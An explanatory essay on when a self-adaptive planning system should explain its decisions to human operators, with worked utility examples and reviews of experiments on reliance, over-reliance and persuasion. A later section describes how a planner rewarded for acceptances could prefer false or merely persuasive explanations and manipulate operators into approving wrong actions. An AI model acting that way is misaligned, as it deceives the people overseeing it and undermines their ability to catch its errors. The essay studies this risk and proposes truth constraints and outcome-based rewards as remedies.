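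Suilen and colleagues call an uncertainty set rectangular if the probabilities in different states, or for different actions, don't constrain each other. This property affects how hard it is to compute the worst case, so a modeler may assume independence for convenience. The modeler also has to choose whether the probabilities, once selected, must stay the same. If they can change, the model allows an operator who is attentive only when attention doesn't help. Keeping them fixed is more realistic for a person whose habits are unknown but don't change.

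For a web shop that makes the same decision hundreds of times, regret seems a more sensible measure than the worst case, because a small loss with some operators matters less than a large missed gain with others. Owners who must guarantee a minimum level of service may still prefer the worst case.

### What it is worth to measure an effect

The shop could also find out how well its explanations work before relying on them. Suppose the engineers think the effects are as large as assumed with probability 0.6 and only a quarter as large with probability 0.4. At a cost of 10 points, explaining yields a net gain of 6.8 points in the first case and a net loss of 5.8 in the second.

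Without more information, the shop should explain, because the expected gain is 0.6 × 6.8 − 0.4 × 5.8 = 1.76 points. If it knew the true effects, it would explain only in the first case and expect to gain 0.6 × 6.8 = 4.08 points. Knowing the effects is worth the difference, 4.08 − 1.76 = 2.32 points per rental. Over 500 rentals, that is 1,160 points, so a trial that used up 300 could be worthwhile. Over 50 rentals, it is only 116 points, less than the trial would use up. These are upper limits, because a real trial leaves some doubt about the effects.

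Resolving the same uncertainty has no value if the decision doesn't depend on it. If the explanation cost only 2 points, the shop would gain a net 14.8 points with the full effects and 2.2 with a quarter of them, so it should explain in both cases. At a cost of 18 points, it should stay silent in both. An engineer who can measure only one input should therefore consider whether it could change the decision, not just how wide its range is. In the supervisor example, the damage from a wrong rental may be very uncertain, but if the other assumptions hold, no positive figure for it would change the decision.

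### When a wrong model does no harm

A wrong operator model reduces utility only if it changes the planner's choice. In the example where an explanation halves the operator's chance of failure, explaining was best when the chance of success was between 0.25 and 0.75. If the planner assumes 0.5, it can be wrong by up to 0.25 in either direction and still choose correctly.

Near a break-even point, a small error in the assumed probability can change the decision, but the resulting loss is small. If the planner assumes a chance of 0.7 and the true chance is 0.8, it explains when it should stay silent and loses 2 points. Around both break-even points in this example, each 0.1 of probability changes the difference between the two best options by 4 points, so a planner whose estimate is off by 0.1 loses at most 4 points on a single request. A wrong choice between 76 and 74 points therefore matters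 little unless the planner makes it thousands of times.

This protection fails if the model contains a jump. In the 2015 formula, an error of 0.01 in the value for training can change the chance of success by 0.27, which can lead to a substantial loss. The protection also fails if the model has the wrong sign for an effect and the stakes are high. Suppose a wrong rental does 4,000 points of damage instead of 400. With the assumed effects, explaining gains 10.8 + 60 − 10 = 60.8 points. Even if the explanation didn't change how often operators reject wrong rentals, explaining would gain 0.8 points, so the exact size of a positive effect doesn't change the decision. But if the explanation makes operators 5 percentage points less likely to reject a wrong rental, the shop loses 19.2 points each time it explains.

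## Does the planner gain understanding or only compliance?

Even if an explanation makes operators worse at rejecting wrong rentals, the web shop's records may show an improvement because operators agree with the system more often. Agreement can rise because operators understand the system's decisions, meaning they can correctly judge whether a decision is right, or because they comply, meaning they do what the system proposes whether it is right or wrong.

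In the supervisor example, the explanation improved both kinds of judgement. Suppose a different explanation has the same effect on right rentals but is so convincing that the rejection of wrong ones falls from 0.30 to 0.15:

| | No explanation | Improves understanding | Only persuades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right rentals accepted | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Wrong rentals accepted | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
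| All rentals accepted | 0.79 | 0.883 | 0.913 |
| Gain before cost | 0 | 16.8 | 4.8 |

A planner that counts only acceptances would rank the persuasive explanation first. At a cost of 10 points, that explanation loses 5.2 points each time, while the other gains 6.8. The mistake is easy to make because the shop can count acceptances immediately but learns only later, if at all, which rentals were wrong.

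If the operator became so compliant that they accepted everything, the shop would do no better than if it rented servers without asking anyone, even before counting the cost of explaining.

The planner's goal should be what research on AI advice calls appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition in which people can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. A simple measure is the acceptance rate for right advice minus the rate for wrong advice. In the table, this difference is 10 percentage points without an explanation, 37 with the explanation that improves understanding, and 7 with the persuasive one.

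### An experiment that measured judgement

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) tested whether contrastive explanations help people judge a robot's plans. The robot had to deliver a package in a building. Each participant received a price list for travel time, collisions and intrusiveness, with entries such as one dollar per second of travel, and had to say whether the robot's plan was the best available at those prices. In half of the scenarios it was not, because the robot had planned with different priorities.

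All participants saw the plan on a map, with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. A group of 50 also saw contrastive explanations, which compared the plan with one to three alternatives. The other 49 saw no alternatives. (Garlan's later slides have the two group sizes the other way round.)

Sukkerd and colleagues write that people with explanations were 3.8 times more likely to be correct, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.03 to 7.12. This figure is an odds ratio, so it doesn't mean that they were right 3.8 times as often. The coefficients of the fitted model give the probabilities for a typical participant and question:

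| | Without alternatives | With alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a plan that is the best one | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Rejects a plan that isn't | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Both probabilities rise, as they should if the explanation improves understanding. They are estimates from a model that applies the same odds ratio to both kinds of plan, because the researchers found no significant difference between the two.

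According to Garlan's slides, participants who received no explanation tended to agree with the robot. The model's estimates fit this. Only half of the plans deserved approval, but people would approve about 62% without alternatives and about 57% with them. A planner that measured success by agreement would therefore have recorded these explanations as a failure, even though they made people much better at judging the plans.

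Confidence rose by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 4 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.74). However, participants were about as confident in their judgments of plans that didn't fit their prices as of plans that did, even though they were right less often about the plans that didn't fit. An operator's confidence in an approval is therefore a poor sign that the approval is correct.

The experiment informs four of the planner's parameters, which describe how often the operator accepts right proposals and rejects wrong ones, with and without an explanation. If the stakes are those of the web shop and nine in ten proposed rentals are right, the estimated effects would make an explanation worth about 31 points before its cost, nearly twice the invented figure of 16.8. Even an odds ratio of 2.03, the low end of the interval, would make it worth about 19 points.

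The study doesn't help estimate the cost of explanation. Sukkerd and colleagues report no reading times, and participants worked without time pressure and could use a calculator. The experiment also can't show how often a real system is wrong, because the researchers chose to make half of the plans unsuitable. It provides no evidence about interrupted work, trained operators, or how long the benefit lasts. Garlan and Schmerl's 2020 project report lists this study beside the paper on when a self-adaptive system should explain itself, but doesn't describe using the measured effects in that paper's planner.

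The robot's mistakes were also relatively easy to detect because its priorities were wrong but its figures were correct. A participant could add up the costs of an alternative and see that it was cheaper. In the earlier water plant example, the software trusted a sensor that a technician was calibrating. Any alternatives it calculated from that reading would also have been wrong, even though they would have looked just as orderly.

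### The effort of checking

In research on AI advice, over-reliance means accepting wrong advice. By the early 2020s, several experiments had found that explanations didn't reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed that people decide strategically whether to check the advice, weighing the effort of checking and what they gain from being right against simply accepting it. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to check.

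Five studies tested this by having 731 participants find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people over-relied on the AI equally with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, where explanations saved more work, they reduced over-reliance. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced it further, and so did higher payment for correct answers. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations when they were easy to understand and when the task was hard.

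This matters for a planner, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the shop's supervisor expects one rental in ten to be wrong, and catching a wrong one is worth 30 points of effort to her. Checking a rental is then worth 3 points on average. If comparing the explanation with the dashboard takes 5 points, she approves the rental without checking. If a clearer explanation reduces that to 2 points, she checks. But if the software improves until only one rental in twenty is wrong, checking is worth 1.5 points, and she stops checking even though the explanation hasn't changed.

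So even with the same explanation, the probability that an operator rejects a wrong rental may fall when the system becomes more reliable or when the operator has less time. A planner that measured this probability on quiet nights would overestimate it in a traffic surge. This account also fits the delivery robot, because listing the alternatives with their figures reduced much of the checking to arithmetic.

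### What newer experiments found

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable and gave them advice from a language model that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw a written explanation. Some saw separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the technical data.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked participants to judge whether an AI had correctly answered questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The questions were too hard for most participants to solve, and half of the AI's answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. One group of 25 read an argument for the answer, another read arguments for and against it, and a third saw only the answer.

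| What people saw in addition to the advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Written explanation (Mishra and colleagues) | 69.9 → 74.6% | 60.0 → 62.3% |
| Separate verdicts (Mishra and colleagues) | 69.8 → 74.7% | 58.1 → 64.2% |
| Argument for the answer (Palod and colleagues) | 60.4 → 74.0% | 54.2 → 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against (Palod and colleagues) | 60.4 → 67.7% | 54.2 → 46.9% |

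In the first three rows, people accepted more advice, both right and wrong, though for the written explanation the rise in wrong acceptances could be due to chance. With the used cars, the explanation made decisions about 3 percentage points more accurate, mainly because agreeing more often helps when the advice is usually right. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, but the web shop loses four times as much from accepting a wrong rental as it gains from accepting a right one. The separate verdicts slightly raised accuracy in the experiment, but if they had the same effects in the web shop and 75% of rentals were right, they would lose the shop about 2.4 points per decision before any cost.

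The separate verdicts changed people's decisions only when they agreed. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed, but participants treated agreement as confirmation. The shop's operator could make the same mistake if two monitors that share a faulty data source both reported a surge.

Palod and colleagues' figures don't quite support their conclusion that only the arguments for and against improved both kinds of judgement. People who read a summary of the AI's reasoning also accepted more right answers (66.0%) and fewer wrong ones (51.0%) than those who saw only the answer. Each group also made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the fall in the share accepted, from 54.2% to 46.9%, has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

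If the estimates are roughly correct, though, the best explanation depends on how reliable the system is. With the shop's stakes, if nine in ten rentals are right, the one-sided argument would gain 10.7 points before cost and the two-sided argument 9.5. If seven in ten are right, the one-sided argument would gain 5.0 points and the two-sided argument 13.9. The one-sided argument is better only when more than about 88% of rentals are right. Some persuasion is therefore useful in a system that is nearly always right, but its engineers need to know how reliable it is, and persuasion makes operators less likely to tell them if it is wrong more often than they think.

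Helpfulness ratings can't replace these measurements. Participants found the one-sided argument helpful for 83% of the questions, a higher share than for any other explanation. When they found the AI's full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of its answers, but only 56% of their judgements were correct.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) directly varied how persuasive an AI's explanations were. Its 320 participants predicted whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain income. They followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but no version of the explanation made their decisions more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests that much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions. Participants took much longer to decide after an extremely persuasive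 explanation, even though the timer started only when the whole text was on the screen. A planner that estimates an explanation's cost from its length would not account for that delay.

Other recent results are more encouraging. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested people on reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. With explanations from a language model, people's agreement with correct predictions rose from 62.5% to 89.2%, and the share of wrong predictions they corrected rose from 27.5% to 47.5%. Their accuracy reached 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%. But on visual puzzles, people with such explanations corrected only 16.2% of wrong predictions, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. Each group had only 20 people.

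In a fact-checking study reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations didn't increase over-reliance. Participants could open two evidence passages for each claim, and 64% opened both every time. The researchers found that people often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that citing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers.

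Wherever the results were good, people could compare the explanation with something else, such as the text of a question or a source. That is harder with a verbal account of a visual puzzle, or with a physics solution too advanced for the reader. The studies also differ in their tasks, AI systems and participants, so the difference in results may have other causes. Still, the pattern suggests that an explanation of the cloud quota should link to the provider's own quota page. The planner then has to count the extra time the operator needs to open that page when deciding whether to explain.

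### Could the planner prefer a false explanation?

A planner rewarded for compliance has no reason to prefer true explanations to false ones. Suppose the shop can also send a short false message, for example that the provider has confirmed the surge. It takes 5 seconds to read, and operators then accept 95% of right rentals and 90% of wrong ones. Each second costs half a point:

| Message | Score if every acceptance earns 100 | Expected utility |
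|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 44 |
| Honest explanation, 20 seconds | 78.3 | 50.8 |
| False message, 5 seconds | 92 | 47 |

The planner that counts acceptances sends the false message and ranks the honest explanation slightly below silence. A system that tried many messages and kept the ones operators accepted most often could end up with false ones, even if no engineer intended it, because false explanations can be very convincing. In an experiment with 1,192 people, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) found deceptive explanations more persuasive than honest ones.

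One remedy is to reward the planner for correct decisions. In the example, a planner that maximises expected utility chooses the honest explanation. The reward has to cover the whole outcome, because a planner that earned points for each correct intervention by the operator could earn more by proposing wrong rentals for the operator to catch.

The data for this remedy are slow to collect. To measure a rise in the rejection rate of wrong rentals from 0.30 to 0.45 with a margin of error of 10 percentage points, the engineers would need about 180 wrong rentals with an explanation and 180 without. If one rental in ten is wrong, they would need about 3,600 rentals in total, and somebody would have to determine which were wrong.

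Even a correct reward doesn't rule out lying. If each second subtracts a full point, the honest explanation is worth 40.8, silence 44 and the false message 44.5. The planner would send the false message because the honest explanation takes too long. A second remedy is therefore a truth constraint, which removes false messages from the planner's options whatever their utility.

Planners that correct a person's model of the task already work this way. In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) note that their method sends only corrections that agree with the robot's own model. Without this restriction, they point out, it could find shorter, false explanations. In their example, rubble has blocked several passages in a damaged building, and a teammate asks about a strangely winding route. A true explanation must mention every blocked passage, while the false statement that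 a single door is blocked would satisfy the teammate sooner.

In an online survey, 147 people gave their views on such cases. Their opinions were divided, but they were fairly receptive to white lies in explanations. That support disappeared when they learned that the teammate would find out, unless the teammate was a robot. Operators can often check a system's statements against its logs, so they could realistically discover a lie. If the discovery made an operator ignore half of 30 later messages worth 10 points each, the shop would lose 150 points. The false message was only half a point better than silence, so it would be worth sending only if the chance of discovery were below about 0.3%.

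A truth constraint can only require statements to agree with the system's own model, so a system with a mistaken model will pass on its mistakes without violating the constraint. The constraint also allows misleading selections of true statements. Sreedharan and colleagues note that even a minimal explanation might count as a lie by omission, because it can stay short by relying on the person's remaining false beliefs. To limit this, engineers could require the system to include the best argument against its proposal, such as the most attractive alternative it rejected. This would make explanations longer, so the shop would sometimes have to choose between a slower explanation and none.

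### When an explanation is owed

The operator may be entitled to some explanations even if they don't improve any decision. If the company holds the operator responsible for approving a rental, the operator can reasonably expect to know the reasons for it. A planner that explains only when the gain exceeds the cost doesn't account for this entitlement.

Medicine has had a similar dispute. Chakraborti and Kambhampati quote Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in the nineteenth century that patients should get only as much truth as is good for them, which is close to the planner's rule. They report that support for withholding the truth has since declined among doctors and patients. In the 2004 British case *Chester v Afshar*, the court found against a surgeon who hadn't told a patient about a 1 to 2% risk of paralysis. Chakraborti and Kambhampati also ask what a patient is consenting to if the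 doctor withholds part of the truth. The same question applies to an operator who approves a rental without knowing that it uses up the last of the cloud quota.

The planner can meet such a duty if the owners set a minimum and let it optimise only the explanation beyond that. The minimum might be a log entry for every adaptation and an explanation whenever the operator asks. Neither delays the adaptation unless the operator wants to read first. The entry should record the situation, the estimates and the chosen plan, so that the system can calculate the rejected alternatives if someone later wants to see them.

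An operator who has to approve an adaptation before it happens needs at least a short message first, because a log would give the reasons too late. In the earlier comparison of messages, the 5-second version gained 2.4 points even with a full point deducted per second, so the shop would lose nothing by requiring it. Requiring the full 20-second explanation would lose 3.2 points per rental compared with silence, which owners might accept, but they should know how large the loss is.

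The minimum has to be a fixed requirement, because the planner can trade away any quality that is only weighted in the utility function. Suppose the owners add 15 points of utility for every full explanation. Together with the gain of 16.8 points, this makes explaining worth 31.8 points before deductions. In a severe surge, when each second subtracts 3 points, explaining subtracts 60, so the planner does not explain. A fixed requirement would still apply, so the owners should choose one that the system can meet in a surge without losing too much utility, such as sending the short message immediately and the full explanation once traffic has fallen.
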